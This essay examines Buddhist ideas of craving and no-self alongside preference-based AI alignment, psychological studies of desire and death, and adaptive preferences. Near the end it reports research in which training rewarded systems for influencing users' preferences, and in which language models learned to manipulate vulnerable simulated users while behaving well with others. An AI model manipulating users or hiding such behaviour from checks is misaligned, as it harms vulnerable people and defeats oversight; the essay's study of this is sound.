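In *Biology, Buddhism, and AI* (2022), Thomas Doctor, the biologist Michael Levin and colleagues connect care with intelligence. They describe any goal-directed being by the range of things it can try to affect, which they call its cognitive light cone. A bacterium may pursue nearby sugar, while a person may worry about the climate after her death. On their account, stress is the gap between how things are and how the being is trying to make them, and care is the concern to close such gaps. A bodhisattva's vow has the widest possible range of care because it covers all sentient beings. They recommend the vow as a design principle for advancing intelligence in people and machines.

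Laukkonen and colleagues take this to mean that an AI system's intelligence grows with its compassion. Someone who tries to relieve more kinds of suffering plausibly has to learn more. But a tyrant who wants to control everybody for a thousand years also has to learn a great deal, and his goals cover just as many people. Doctor and colleagues could reply that the tyrant isn't trying to relieve anyone else's stress. That is a good reason not to call him caring, but it also means that a being can become more intelligent without caring more about others.

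Other projects have begun to bring Buddhists and AI researchers together. The Buddhism and AI Initiative aims to help Buddhist communities, technologists and researchers who study contemplation influence how AI develops. *Emptiness and Emerging AI* describes a symposium in London where 30 AI researchers, Buddhist teachers and practitioners discussed whether ideas such as emptiness and interdependence could make AI safer. Wisdom & AI, an independent network, organised the symposium. Fionn Inglis, one of the symposium's three facilitators, co-wrote the paper on Contemplative AI, so the event shows interest in the approach but is not independent support for it.

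### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also reject preference matching, but for reasons that don't depend on Buddhism. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that these values may not be measurable on a single scale. Someone choosing between a better job and living near her mother may have no fixed way to weigh one against the other, and her preference may change with the context.

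They also criticise the usual way of inferring preferences from behaviour. Many AI researchers assume that the probability of a choice c is

P(c) ∝ exp(β E[U(c)])

where E[U(c)] is the expected utility of the choice and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Suppose a smoker accepts nine out of ten cigarettes that people offer her. For any positive β, a machine using this formula will conclude that smoking has the higher utility for her. It can treat the occasional refusal as a random slip, but not the smoking as a regular mistake, which is how a Buddhist would describe craving. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite prospect theory and other psychological research to show that people's departures from the formula are systematic.

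They want AI systems to follow norms suited to their social roles, which the people affected would negotiate and agree on, instead of matching preferences. For example, a student may want an AI tutor to write her essay, but students, parents and teachers could agree that a good tutor wouldn't do that. Nobody has to decide whether the student's wish is craving or whether she has an enduring self, so people who disagree about Buddhism could still agree on how the tutor should behave.

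Such agreements can also serve craving. Gamblers and bookmakers might agree that a good betting assistant should find the most exciting bet as quickly as possible. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could answer that the gamblers' families should also have a say. But if most people want machines that feed their cravings, negotiation alone won't prevent that.

### Character and outcomes

What character an AI should have is a separate question from what it should bring about. A compassionate assistant might let people pursue whatever they liked, and an AI that cared about nobody might run a monastery full of wise and generous monks. Keown and Garfield describe minds that a good future would contain. Laukkonen and colleagues mainly describe the mind of a machine, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mainly describe how a machine acts in a role.

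Laukkonen and colleagues connect the two questions when they predict that a contemplative AI might promote well-being at personal, social and ecological scales, and not "merely serve human ends". To do that, the AI would need some idea of what well-being is. They suggest, more speculatively, that it might come to recognise pleasant and unpleasant experiences as having value in themselves. If it judged futures only by those experiences, it would rank them by something very close to E(x), the sum of pleasure minus suffering, which can favour replacing Ana. A caring character might stop the AI from killing her, but this view of value would still imply that sparing her made the world worse.

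### When people's aims conflict

Suppose that half the people in a valley want to live there in silence and without machines, while the other half want to build a loud, inventive city. An AI that cares about all of them has to help plan the valley, and it predicts how much distress each group would feel, from 0 to 10:

| Future | Quiet group | City group |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet valley | 1 | 6 |
| City | 6 | 1 |
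| Divided valley | 4 | 4 |
| Fighting | 9 | 9 |

Care rules out the fighting, which is worse for everyone, but it doesn't rank the other three outcomes. If the AI adds up the distress, the quiet valley and the city tie at 7 and the divided valley is worse, at 8. If it gives priority to whoever would suffer most, the divided valley is best. A caring person could choose either rule. Laukkonen and colleagues' formula for boundless care doesn't help, because it includes other people's well-being but has no rule for weighing one person's well-being against another's. If the AI breaks the tie using what each group wants, it is again using preferences to decide which future is better.

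The best reply is that nobody needs a complete ranking. Keown and Garfield can say that a wise person recognises and rejects cruel futures, and that people can choose among the rest by a procedure they all accept as fair. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend such agreements. The preference theorist isn't much better off, because W(x) also depends on comparing one person's gains with another's. Care may also reduce the conflict. If the people who want a city come to see the quiet group as neighbours rather than obstacles, they may be happy to build it somewhere else.

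This reply works best when many AI systems have limited roles and people can revise their agreements. A single system with the power to settle the valley's future permanently would need to know which acceptable future to choose, or whose procedure to follow. Even a fair procedure may go wrong if only the quiet group has trained itself out of craving. Its members will probably find it easier to give way, and the valley may go to the people who crave it most, so the procedure has to protect people who don't press their own claims.

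## Evidence on desire, satisfaction and belief in a self

Psychologists could test whether people who train themselves out of craving find it easier to give way to others. They can also test whether wanting feels bad, whether satisfaction fades, whether people crave things they don't enjoy, and whether denying that the self exists changes what people want. The doctrine as a whole is harder to test, partly because it includes kinds of suffering that Buddhists say most people don't notice.

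### How people feel while they want something

In *Testing Buddha*, Murphy, Ozaki and colleagues (2021) compared how happy people were when they wanted something and when they didn't. They used data from 101 adults in the United States and Canada and 237 in Japan, who received seven messages a day for a week. Each message led to a short survey asking whether they had a desire, how far it conflicted with other goals, whether they had acted on it, and how happy they were on a scale from −3 to +3.

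| | US and Canada | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Answers reporting no desire | 1,734 | 5,420 |
| Answers reporting a current desire not yet acted on | 310 | 652 |
| Happiness gap between the two | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Gap when the desire conflicted little with other goals | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| Gap with medium conflict | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Gap with high conflict | 1.21 | 1.27 |

People were less happy while they wanted something, even when the desire hardly conflicted with their other goals, so inner conflict can't be the whole explanation. But Murphy and colleagues accept that the results fit equally well with unhappiness causing desire, since unhappy people may look for something to cheer them up. Something else could also cause both, as when tiredness lowers someone's mood and makes her want to sleep.

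The comparison leaves out desires that people had already begun to satisfy, which were nearly two thirds of the current desires they reported. Murphy and colleagues excluded these because acting on a desire can raise happiness by meeting a need, or lower it through guilt. They therefore compared not wanting something with wanting it and not yet having it. A desire theorist would also expect people to feel worse in the second case.

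They also told participants to report only appetitive desires, the kind that pull a person towards an object or activity. This left out "cooler" wants such as long-term goals and the wish for nirvana, which Murphy and colleagues think may be necessary for happiness. The instruction resembles the distinction between craving and chanda, but participants had to apply it to their own desires. The survey didn't distinguish people who wanted to work because they craved praise from people who cared about the work.

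To support the Buddhist claim more strongly, an experiment would have to produce desires in people chosen at random and measure the whole episode, including the satisfaction. Suppose a man's happiness falls by 0.8 points, as in the study, for the half hour he waits for lunch, and lunch then raises it by 0.6 points for an hour. The figures other than the 0.8 are hypothetical. He loses 24 point-minutes of happiness and gains 36, a net gain of 12. If he has to wait three hours, he loses 144, and the same lunch doesn't make up for it.

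Even if a person felt worse over the whole episode, that would not refute desire theory, because people can prefer to feel worse, as Freud did when he refused painkillers.

### Whether satisfaction lasts

Murphy and colleagues measured happiness only from moment to moment, so their results don't show how long people benefit from getting what they want. Hedonic adaptation is the return to one's usual level of happiness after a gain. To measure it, psychologists need to follow people from before a gain, such as a promotion, until years afterwards, and compare them with people who wanted the same thing but didn't get it.

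Such a study would have to distinguish two Buddhist claims, that the pleasure fades and that the craving grows. If the promoted people were back to their usual mood after a year but wanted the next promotion no more strongly than they had wanted this one, only the first claim would be true of them. If they were still happier ten years later, their satisfaction would have lasted in the everyday sense. An Abhidharma philosopher could still say that nothing lasts beyond a moment, a claim that no survey could provide evidence against.

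Taking addictive drugs sometimes leads to runaway craving but usually doesn't, even though these drugs ought to be a good case for the claim that craving grows when people feed it. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, report that 25 to 40 per cent of people who try heroin become addicted, and that under 4 per cent of those who receive opioids for pain go on to problematic use. Many people who abuse drugs in their teens or twenties stop on their own by their thirties or forties. These figures count people with drug problems and don't measure the strength of anyone's desires, so they provide little evidence about desires for promotions or holidays.

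Evidence that most satisfactions fade would also not settle how valuable they are. A hedonist can count a pleasant month as good even if its effects are gone by the next. For a desire theorist, the promoted woman has what she wanted for as long as she holds the job and wants it, whether or not it still cheers her up.

### Wanting without liking

In the 1980s, many neuroscientists believed that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, produced the pleasure of food and drugs. Kent Berridge and his colleagues tested this by watching rats' faces. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. The researchers destroyed 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the parts of the brain they were studying. The rats never again ate or drank voluntarily, but they still licked their lips when the researchers put a sweet solution in their mouths. Stimulating the dopamine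 system made rats pursue food more without seeming to enjoy it more.

Berridge recalls in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* that this surprised him and his colleagues, who had assumed that wanting and liking necessarily went together. Later studies found a similar separation in people. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who have too little dopamine, gave normal ratings to sugar and milkshakes even when they were apathetic about rewards.

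Robinson and Berridge use these findings to explain addiction. In vulnerable people, repeated drug use makes the dopamine system react more strongly to anything associated with the drug. The change can last for years after they stop, so they may want the drug more and more while liking it the same or less.

In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They noticed no pleasure from the dose, and the researchers detected no change in their heart rate or blood pressure. The users said both buttons were worthless and often insisted that they had tried them equally, but they had pressed the cocaine button more. Someone who inferred preferences from behaviour would conclude that they preferred the cocaine, although they neither enjoyed it nor knew they were choosing it.

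In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, Rolls argues against separating wanting and liking so sharply. In his theory, the brain specifies each reward only once, and this explains both why an animal works for the reward and how the animal feels on getting it. He calls the dissociation "apparent" and connects "wanting" with learned approach behaviour, though he agrees that this behaviour contributes to addiction.

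*Investigating mood-modification, withdrawal, and sensitization in compulsive sexual behaviour* found that people with the condition reported more wanting than a comparison group, but no more liking. In both groups, more explicit material increased both wanting and liking. This suggests that one group can want more than another without liking more, even though wanting and liking usually rise and fall together.

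These findings make Parfit's objection to the summative theory less hypothetical. As *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* explains, the strength of a triggered urge depends on what a person has learned to associate with the cue and on the current state of her dopamine system. Suppose, for illustration, that these multiply:

s = a × k

Here a is the learned association and k is how reactive the system is. If drug use raises k from 1 to 3, a desire of strength 4 rises to 12. Under the summative theory, satisfying each urge is then three times as valuable, although the drug feels no better and the person may sincerely want to quit.

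This is much less of a problem for the theory that counts only global preferences. Berridge and Robinson put "wanting" in quotation marks to distinguish cue-triggered urges from ordinary wanting, in which a person has a goal in mind. A woman who has thought for months about moving to the coast may have a strong preference that has little to do with such urges. A Buddhist would need evidence that people's considered plans also differ from what they enjoy or endorse to extend the finding to her.

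"Wanting" and craving also don't match exactly. In the Buddhist account, craving follows a pleasant feeling tone, but the cocaine users reported no pleasant feeling. The rats without dopamine had no urge to grasp, but they differed from arhats, who still eat and drink. A drug that worked by removing dopamine would stop people from pursuing anything, including other people's welfare.

The experiments can't show that pleasure is what matters, even if wanting without liking seems bad to anyone who values pleasure. A novelist might want to finish her book, get little pleasure from writing it, and be right to think it worth the effort. Unlike the cocaine users, she knows what she is doing and endorses it, and we can't determine from brain chemistry alone how much that should count.

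### Monks, medicine and the fear of death

Buddhists also expect people who stop believing in a lasting self to fear death less and give more to others. In *Death and the Self* (2018), Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues tested this by comparing Tibetan monastics in India with lay Tibetans, Bhutanese Buddhists, Hindus from around Varanasi, and Americans. They first asked 520 people how connected they would be to their future selves after a week, a year and five years, and whether they had an unchanging core self.

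To measure fear, the researchers gave a larger group of 1,585 people a questionnaire about dying in a year. Four of its 31 items concern the destruction of the self. Finally, 1,181 people imagined having a disease that would kill them in six months. They could take a single dose of medicine and live six months longer, or give it to a stranger with the same disease. The stranger's gain ranged from a month or less to more than five years.

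| Group | Connectedness to future self (0–100) | Belief in a core self (1–7) | Fear of self-annihilation (1–7) | Never gave up the medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tibetan monastics | 6.1 | 1.71 | 5.74 | 72.1% |
| Lay Tibetans | 49.0 | 3.11 | 3.04 | Not asked |
| Bhutanese | 52.1 | 2.99 | 3.63 | Not asked |
| Hindus | 56.8 | 5.38 | 3.27 | 34.3% |
| American Christians | 78.7* | 5.45* | 3.11 | 25.7% |
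| Non-religious Americans | 78.7* | 5.45* | 3.33 | 31.2% |

*Average for all Americans in the sample.

The monastics denied the self most firmly, and 95 per cent said the doctrine helped them cope with death. They also feared the destruction of the self much more than any other group. Nichols and colleagues call this a greater fear of death in their abstract, but the monastics' total questionnaire scores were no higher than those of most other groups.

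The medicine results are perhaps more striking. Every monastic in the sample expected to have no connection with the person they would be in five years, and the group's average rating for connection over the three periods was 6 out of 100. Yet most of them chose six more months of life for their future self over more than five years for a stranger. If denying the self made people impartial, as Śāntideva hoped, the monastics should have been the most willing to give the medicine away.

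### Rival explanations

The monastics may have been more honest. Nichols and colleagues can't rule this out, but it would mean that Hindus, Christians and non-religious Americans had all been less honest, and it isn't obvious which answer would have made a person look good. The monastics may also have thought that their lives did more good than a stranger's. If so, their answers could be impartial, though mistaken or conceited. Offering the medicine to another monk instead of a stranger would help test this.

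The wording of the questionnaire might also have misled them, since it is odd to ask people who think the self is an illusion whether its destruction frightens them. But when Nichols and colleagues asked 30 senior Tibetan scholars to answer the same items as a good Buddhist should, the scholars averaged only 2.23. They evidently understood the items as questions about a fear that Buddhists ought to overcome.

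Nichols and colleagues think the monastics most likely accept the doctrine without having absorbed it. When people remember a first kiss, it seem to them that they are the same person who was there, whatever they believe about selves. Even Milarepa, a celebrated Tibetan yogi, describes finding his mother's bones as something that happened to him. Tibetan philosophers distinguish a learned belief in a self from an innate grasping at self. The belief comes from bad philosophy and can be removed by argument, but only long meditation can remove the grasping. None of the participants was a long-term meditator.

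Psychologists make a similar distinction. Lindahl and Britton (2019), in *Buddhist meditation and changes in the Sense of Self*, cite research that divides the sense of self into several processes, from the story people tell about their lives to a more basic sense of being a body. Classroom study could change the story a monk tells about his life without changing the other processes, much as Ruth could accept that nothing lasts and stay attached to her poems.

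This explains why the monastics were no less afraid than other people, but not why they were more afraid. Nichols and colleagues suggest that the doctrine may have weakened their sense of continuing into another life but not their sense of continuing through this one. Death would then end the only self they felt they had. But the monastics reported believing in an afterlife as much as the other religious groups did, so this explanation also works only if what they felt differed from what they said.

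This explanation, like the claim that full understanding ends attachment, needs an independent test of who has the insight, such as hours of practice or a teacher's judgement. Even then, the result would show how the insight affects people but not whether the doctrine is true, because a doctrine can frighten or comfort people whether or not it is true.

### Long-term meditators

Dor-Ziderman, Schweitzer and colleagues in Israel have since studied people with much more practice. For *Training the embodied self in its impermanence* (2025), they recorded the brain activity of 38 insight meditators looking at faces. Participants saw a word that was either related to death or merely negative, then several pictures of their own face or a stranger's, and then a blend of the two faces. The brain normally responds to such a change within about a third of a second.

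In an earlier sample from the general population, this response disappeared only when a death-related word accompanied the person's own face. The researchers took this as a sign that the brain automatically treats death as something that happens to other people. The meditators still had the response, which the researchers read as acceptance of death.

A follow-up study makes these results harder to interpret. Dor-Ziderman, David and Berkovich-Ohana (2025), in *Intact neurophysiological markers of death denial in long-term ayahuasca users*, gave the same task to 50 people who had taken ayahuasca, a psychedelic brew, an average of 58 times. Nearly all had experienced a strong dissolution of the self. Their brains responded like those of the general population, yet they reported less fear of death than either the general population or the meditators. A person can therefore have experienced a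 loss of self and report little fear of death while her automatic reactions still resemble most people's. The groups took part at different times, and participants were not randomly assigned to meditation or ayahuasca.

The meditators may also not have accepted death in the sense that matters here. Their median certainty that consciousness continues after death was 80 per cent. The median was 90 per cent among the ayahuasca users, so this belief doesn't explain the difference between the groups, but it might still have made death easier for the meditators to face. Among the ayahuasca users, stronger signs of denial went with greater satisfaction with life, but this was one of several correlations tested and wasn't statistically significant after correction for their number. If the correlation were real, someone who measured welfare by life satisfaction would have a reason to leave the denial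 alone.

Other traditions produce similar results without teaching that there is no self. *Contemplative Practice and Responses to Mortality Salience* (2026) reports that, after a reminder of death, long-term Sufi meditators came up with an average of 0.75 death-related words, compared with 0.33 for non-meditators. The researchers interpret this as less avoidance, though it could also mean that the Sufis were more preoccupied with death. Sufism is part of Islam, which teaches that people have souls, so if the meditators were more at ease with death, they didn't need the Buddhist doctrine to become so.

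The closest evidence to a measure of craving comes from Isha Yoga, which isn't Buddhist either. Saketh, Sasidharan and colleagues (2026), in *Non-duality in brain and experience of advanced meditators*, gave a questionnaire on non-attachment to 42 advanced meditators, 33 novices and 28 people who didn't meditate, and the meditators scored higher. In a smaller group of 70, people who reported less separation between themselves and the world while meditating also tended to report less attachment (a correlation of 0.51). That fits the Buddhist idea that grasping depends on a sense of being a separate self. But people who are less attached to begin with may be more likely to keep meditating, and long-term meditators know they are supposed to be unattached.

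Random assignment avoids the first of these problems. *Effects of Mindful Practices on Terror of Mortality* (Anālayo, Medvedev and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomized trial of brief mindfulness practices. *Embracing change* cites the trial as evidence that such training lowers people's stated fear of death. But a brief practice is very different from the prolonged meditation that Tibetan philosophers think necessary, and fear of death is only one of the things that craving is supposed to explain.

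A better test would randomly assign volunteers to several years of insight meditation or equally demanding training, and offer them real choices before and after, like the one about the medicine. If the meditators gave more away and found it easier to do without things they had wanted, Buddhists would have good evidence that practice changes people's preferences. A preference theorist could accept that evidence and still ask which set of preferences should count.

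## Whether anyone may change or override people's desires

Even if years of insight meditation made people calmer and more generous, and many of their earlier desires had rested on a mistake, it would still be unclear what a teacher, a government or an AI system may do to people who never asked for the training. In some Buddhist texts the Buddha uses a trick to lead people away from their desires, while in others he tells them to test a teaching for themselves.

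### The burning house

In *The Lotus Sutra*, a Mahāyāna scripture, the Buddha tells of a rich man whose house catches fire while his children are playing inside. He is strong enough to carry them out, but the only doorway is narrow and they might fall. He shouts at them to run, but they don't know what a fire is, so they look at him and go on playing. He then tells them that a sheep cart, a deer cart and an ox cart, the toys they like best, are waiting outside. They rush out, pushing each other, and he gives every child the same magnificent ox cart.

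The story illustrates skilful means (upāya), which is teaching people whatever will help them at their present stage, even if it isn't the final truth. The three carts stand for three religious paths that the Buddha had taught earlier. He now reveals that there was only ever one, the path to becoming a buddha. He asks his disciple Śāriputra whether the father deceived his children. Śāriputra says no, because they escaped with their lives and got marvellous toys. He adds that the father would not have deceived them even if he had given them no carts, because he had meant all along to save them.

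This last claim goes too far. If the children had run out and found nothing, their father would have deceived them, though he might have been right to do so. The story also makes the trick easy to accept. The people in danger are children, there is no time to educate them, and anyone outside can see the fire, including the children once they escape. Adults who enjoy their ambitions deny that they are in danger, and if Buddhists are right, it may take years of practice to change their minds. The Buddha calls all beings his children, and anyone who accepts that description already accepts that he knows better than they do.

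The father never uses his strength. The Buddha points this out and says that he too has powers he doesn't use, because people who are still burning could not understand his wisdom. The children leave on their own because of a desire they already had, so the passage supports luring people but not dragging them. But the Buddha's reason is that power alone wouldn't save anyone. He doesn't say that using it would be wrong, so the chapter gives an official little reason to refrain from a kind of force that did work.

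The Buddha has led Śāriputra by skilful means. Śāriputra believed that he had reached nirvana, and now he learns that he hasn't. He admits that he first suspected Māra, the tempter of Buddhist legend, of impersonating the Buddha. That was a sensible worry, since a deceiver could also claim that all his earlier teachings were provisional. The Buddha's profound and fluent teaching reassures Śāriputra, but fluency would be poor evidence that a persuasive machine had good intentions.

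### Testing a teaching

The Kālāmas of Kesaputta had a similar problem. Visiting teachers each praised their own doctrine and disparaged everyone else's, so the Kālāmas asked the Buddha whom to believe. In Thanissaro Bhikkhu's translation of the *Kalama Sutta*, he tells them not to go by tradition, scripture, inference or the thought that somebody is their teacher. He says they should abandon a quality when they know for themselves that it leads to harm and that wise people criticise it. When he asks whether greed does a person good or harm, they answer that it does harm, and they agree that greedy people kill, steal and lie.

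Soma Thera's translation, *Kalama Sutta*, is subtitled "The Buddha's Charter of Free Inquiry". Thanissaro objects in a note that the Buddha isn't giving people permission to follow their own preferences. On his reading, they have to test a belief by its results, then check their view of those results against the experience of wise people, in case their own view is biased. This reading is closer to the wording of the discourse than the subtitle is. The Kālāmas have to know the answer themselves, so nobody else can finish the test for them, even though they aren't the best judges of everything.

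The test works better for some desires than for others. Everyone can see the harm a thief does, but it is much harder to see what harm a poet does by hoping for readers. The Buddha does offer the Kālāmas a reason that doesn't depend on rebirth, which is that someone free of hostility lives at ease in this life, but a sceptic could accept that and keep her ambitions.

Entry to the monastic order is voluntary in a similar way. A man has to ask for ordination, and the monks ask him whether he is a free man, has debts and has his parents' consent. He can leave later by telling someone who understands him that he is giving up the training. But people can influence a voluntary choice. In a story from the Pali canon, the Buddha's half-brother Nanda wants to leave the order because he can't stop thinking about a woman who glanced back at him with her hair half combed. The Buddha shows him five hundred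 heavenly nymphs and guarantees that he will have them if he stays. Nanda practises hard to win the nymphs, and the other monks jeer at him as a hired man. Eventually he becomes an arhat and releases the Buddha from the promise. As with the carts, the Buddha removes one desire by appealing to another, but Nanda knows what he is practising for and can leave at any time.

### Berlin's inner citadel

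The philosopher Isaiah Berlin, in *Two Concepts of Liberty*, objected to such manipulation even when it benefits people. He thought that lying to people for their own good, or steering them with rewards, treats them as material for somebody else's plan. The father's carts are such rewards. A parent may treat small children this way for a few minutes, but Berlin was writing about adults.

Berlin also doubted that people become freer by giving up desires they can't satisfy. He called this a retreat into an "inner citadel" and named "Buddhist sages" among those who make it. He compared it to cutting off a wounded leg instead of healing it, then training oneself to want nothing that requires a leg. He accepted that self-denial may bring serenity and strength, but he thought the doctrine behind it was a sublime form of sour grapes. He argued that if freedom were just the ability to do what one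 wishes, a tyrant could liberate his subjects by conditioning them to wish for less.

This is a good objection to describing the end of craving as political freedom. However, the Buddha promised an end to suffering, and someone can want that without claiming that it makes her freer. The picture of a retreat also doesn't fit Bhaddiya, who gave up a throne he already had. Berlin could answer that Bhaddiya really wanted to enjoy his kingdom without fear of losing it, and that he stopped wanting this because he couldn't get it. Whether this was sour grapes depends on why he stopped wanting it.

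Berlin was more worried about what rulers do with such ideas. He accepted that it is sometimes justifiable to coerce people for the sake of something they would pursue if they were better informed, such as public health. He objected to the further claim that a "real" self, unknown to their everyday self, has already chosen it. He called this a "monstrous impersonation", because a ruler who believes it no longer has to count coercion as a harm. CEV could be abused in the same way if its operators described what people would want as what they want now.

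The no-self doctrine gives some protection here, though this is an inference that Berlin doesn't discuss. If there is no real self inside Ana, no official can claim to speak for it. But many Mahāyāna Buddhists believe that everyone has buddha-nature, the potential to become a buddha, and an official could claim to speak for that. He could also say that he was reducing suffering, without mentioning selves at all. Berlin warned that anyone who can redefine what a person is can make freedom mean whatever he likes, and a Buddhist ruler could do this as easily as any other.

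### Content with very little

Berlin's tyrant is a problem for preference theorists too. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) names the problem after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. An adaptive preference is one that has shrunk in this way to fit what a person can get. In a preface to a later edition, the philosopher Richard Holton points out that if only the satisfaction of desires matters, changing the desire is as good as supplying the grapes. But the fox would have been better off with the grapes, and people who adapted without limit would be satisfied with whatever a government did to them.

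In *The Standard of Living*, the economist Sen (1985) imagines a man who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but whom religion or propaganda has made satisfied with his life. Sen does not find it credible that this man is doing well. Because the man is happy, the example is a problem for those who rank futures by pleasure as well as for preference theorists. It is also uncomfortable for Buddhists, since Sen lists religion first among the things that might have conditioned him.

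In *Women and Human Development*, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes Jayamma, who did heavier work than the men at a brick kiln in India for lower pay. She didn't complain, because she thought that was how things were and would be. Nussbaum also met women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh who were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme reached them, they apparently felt no anger and didn't think they were malnourished. Afterwards they were much more discontented and demanded water, electricity and a health visitor. Nussbaum reports that they were happy with the improvements and wouldn't have chosen to go back.

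The programme worked by making people want more. If a teacher of contentment had reached the women first, they might have been calmer but still had dirty water. Nussbaum rejects both the view that all existing preferences count equally and the view that experts should ignore what people want, which she calls platonism. She thinks a government should make sure that people are able to eat well and get medical care, but let them decide whether to do so, as a monk does when he chooses to fast.

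### Resignation and insight

Holton remarks that "the fox is no Buddhist". Someone who follows a Buddhist strategy deliberately tries to change his desires to fit the world, whereas the fox's desire changes without his knowledge. The economist Serge-Christophe Kolm distinguished the fox from a Buddhist differently, in a sentence that Elster uses as the epigraph to the chapter *Sour grapes* (reissued 2016). Kolm thought that "these grapes are too green" would be good Buddhism if the fox hadn't reached it through an illusion about the grapes. A Buddhist should see through the illusion in the desire, and he can do that even if he admits the grapes are sweet.

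Buddhists make a similar distinction. Buddhaghosa, a fifth-century Theravāda commentator, called the indifference of an ignorant person the "near enemy" of equanimity, because the two are easy to confuse. Payutto's account of wholesome desire includes the wish for one's own body to be healthy. A woman who had given up craving would still want clean water for herself and her neighbours. So by Buddhist standards too, the women in Andhra Pradesh had not achieved anything by not minding.

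It is harder to say how an outsider could tell resignation from insight. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, examines several ways of separating adaptive preferences from deliberate changes of character:

- A deliberate change is conscious. But most preferences form unconsciously, including the desire for food, and there is usually nothing wrong with them.
- In a deliberate change, a person's desires about her desires are in charge. But a wife may have grown up wanting to be obedient, and may suppress her wish not to wash the dishes for that reason. Her rebellious wish seems more her own than the obedient one.

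Colburn proposes instead that adaptive preferences depend on covert influence, meaning that the person can't be aware of what explains them. The fox couldn't keep believing that the grapes were sour if he knew he believed it only because they were out of reach. A nun who has given up ambition should be able to explain how she came to do so and still not want it back.

This test is better than the others, but if craving survives only as long as people don't notice the mistake behind it, many everyday cravings also depend on covert influence. The ambitious lawyer may then be no more autonomous than the fox. Colburn doesn't discuss this problem. The test could also count someone as autonomous because she knows exactly why she has given up, yet Zimmerman argues in *Sour Grapes, Self-Abnegation and Character Building* (2003) that people can compromise their autonomy by deliberately resigning themselves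 to oppression.

Bovens's *Sour grapes and character planning* (1992) adds another sign of deliberate change, which is that it leaves a person with coherent preferences. A fox that sneers at one bunch of grapes but still steals grapes elsewhere hasn't changed its mind about grapes. An observer could therefore test people by offering them what they say they don't want. If Jayamma took equal pay as soon as she could get it, her silence had been resignation, but if she refused it, she might have insight or be afraid of her employer.

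If insight is rare, many of the people who pass even a good test for it would only be resigned. As an invented example, suppose that 10 of 100 contented people have insight, the other 90 are resigned, and the test classifies 90 per cent of each group correctly. It would pass 9 of the people with insight and 9 of the resigned, so half of those who passed would be resigned. A government or AI system that treated contentment as wisdom would face this problem with every poor population that didn't complain. It would be safer to first supply what people lack, such as water, and see who declines it.

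### Bhutan

Bhutan, a Buddhist kingdom in the Himalayas, has tried to measure how well its people live without relying only on what they want. King Jigme Singye Wangchuck introduced the phrase "Gross National Happiness" in the 1970s, and an official index followed around 2010. Surveyors ask people about 33 indicators in nine equally weighted areas: psychological well-being, health, education, use of time, culture, government, community, environment and living standards. For each indicator, a person either reaches a fixed standard of sufficiency or doesn't. Anyone who reaches it in at least 66 per cent of the indicators, by weight, counts as happy. The index is

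G = h + (1 − h)a

Here h is the share of people who count as happy, and a is the average share of indicators in which everyone else reaches sufficiency. In the 2022 survey h was 0.481 and a was about 0.578, so G was 0.781. G was 0.743 in 2010 and 0.756 in 2015.

Sen's contented pauper would rightly score badly on this index. Life satisfaction is only one indicator, and spirituality, which covers prayer, meditation and thinking about karma, has the same weight. The culture section includes *driglam namzha*, the traditional code of etiquette and dress. A happy atheist who ignores the dress code therefore loses marks for lacking things she doesn't want, though she can miss a third of the index and still count as happy. The index corrects for adaptive preferences only because officials and their advisers have decided what a good life contains.

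In 1989, under the same king, the government began to enforce the code of dress and etiquette across the country and stopped the teaching of Nepali in schools. Many people in the south spoke Nepali, and most of them were Hindus. A census had already classified many of them as illegal immigrants. After protests in 1990, the authorities arrested many people and drove others out, making some of those who left sign forms saying they were leaving voluntarily. More than 100,000 people ended up in refugee camps in Nepal. The government maintained that many of them had been in Bhutan illegally or had left by choice.

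The expulsions happened some twenty years before the index existed, so it did not cause them, and they had more to do with national identity than with craving. But the state that later measured culture had already expelled people whose culture differed. An average can also hide an expulsion. If 80 people score 0.8 and 20 score 0.4, the average is 0.72, and expelling the 20 raises it to 0.8. Any measure of a good future has to keep counting the people a policy removes.

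### Satisfying, calming and teaching

An AI system can influence people's desires much more directly than a census can. Suppose Ana is overworked and badly wants a promotion. One system helps her get it, another persuades her to be content without it, and a third does neither until she asks it why she wants the promotion so much.

A system judged by how well it satisfies people's desires can also score well by changing them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, a 2024 paper by Micah Carroll, Stuart Russell and colleagues, shows that if designers wrongly assume preferences are fixed, common training methods may reward a system for influencing people in ways they don't want.

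It is difficult to choose which of a person's preferences to judge outcomes by. Suppose Ana would now give the promotion a 6 and a quiet life without ambition a 2, but would give the quiet life a 9 if the system persuaded her to give up her ambition. The system should help her get promoted if it goes by her current preferences, but persuade her if it goes by the ones she would end up with. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of handling such changes, and found that each either risks unwanted influence or makes the system too cautious to be very useful. For example, a rule that permits only what both the earlier and the later Ana would approve might stop the system from teaching her anything that changed her mind.

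Marcus Williams, Carroll and colleagues also reported in 2024 that language models trained on feedback from simulated users learned to identify and manipulate the users who were open to manipulation, while behaving well with everybody else. This happened even when only 2 per cent of the users were open to manipulation. Because the users were simulated, the result shows only that this can happen. But it suggests that a system rewarded for satisfying people could learn to feed the cravings of those least able to resist, and that checking a few typical users would not reveal this.

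The calming system is very close to Berlin's tyrant, especially if Ana's employer is paying for it, even though it might look more Buddhist. At the brick kiln, it would have helped Jayamma feel better about her wages. In Sangpo and Green (2026), *Lessons from Buddhist ethics for AI*, the Tibetan monk Geshe Lodoe Sangpo gives a Buddhist reason against such systems. He worries about AI that makes everything easy and relieves distress for the moment without regard to a person's long-term good. He says people grow through practice and difficulty, and he repeats a comparison with someone who sends a robot to the gym. The robot lifts the weights and gets the score, but its owner's muscles waste away.

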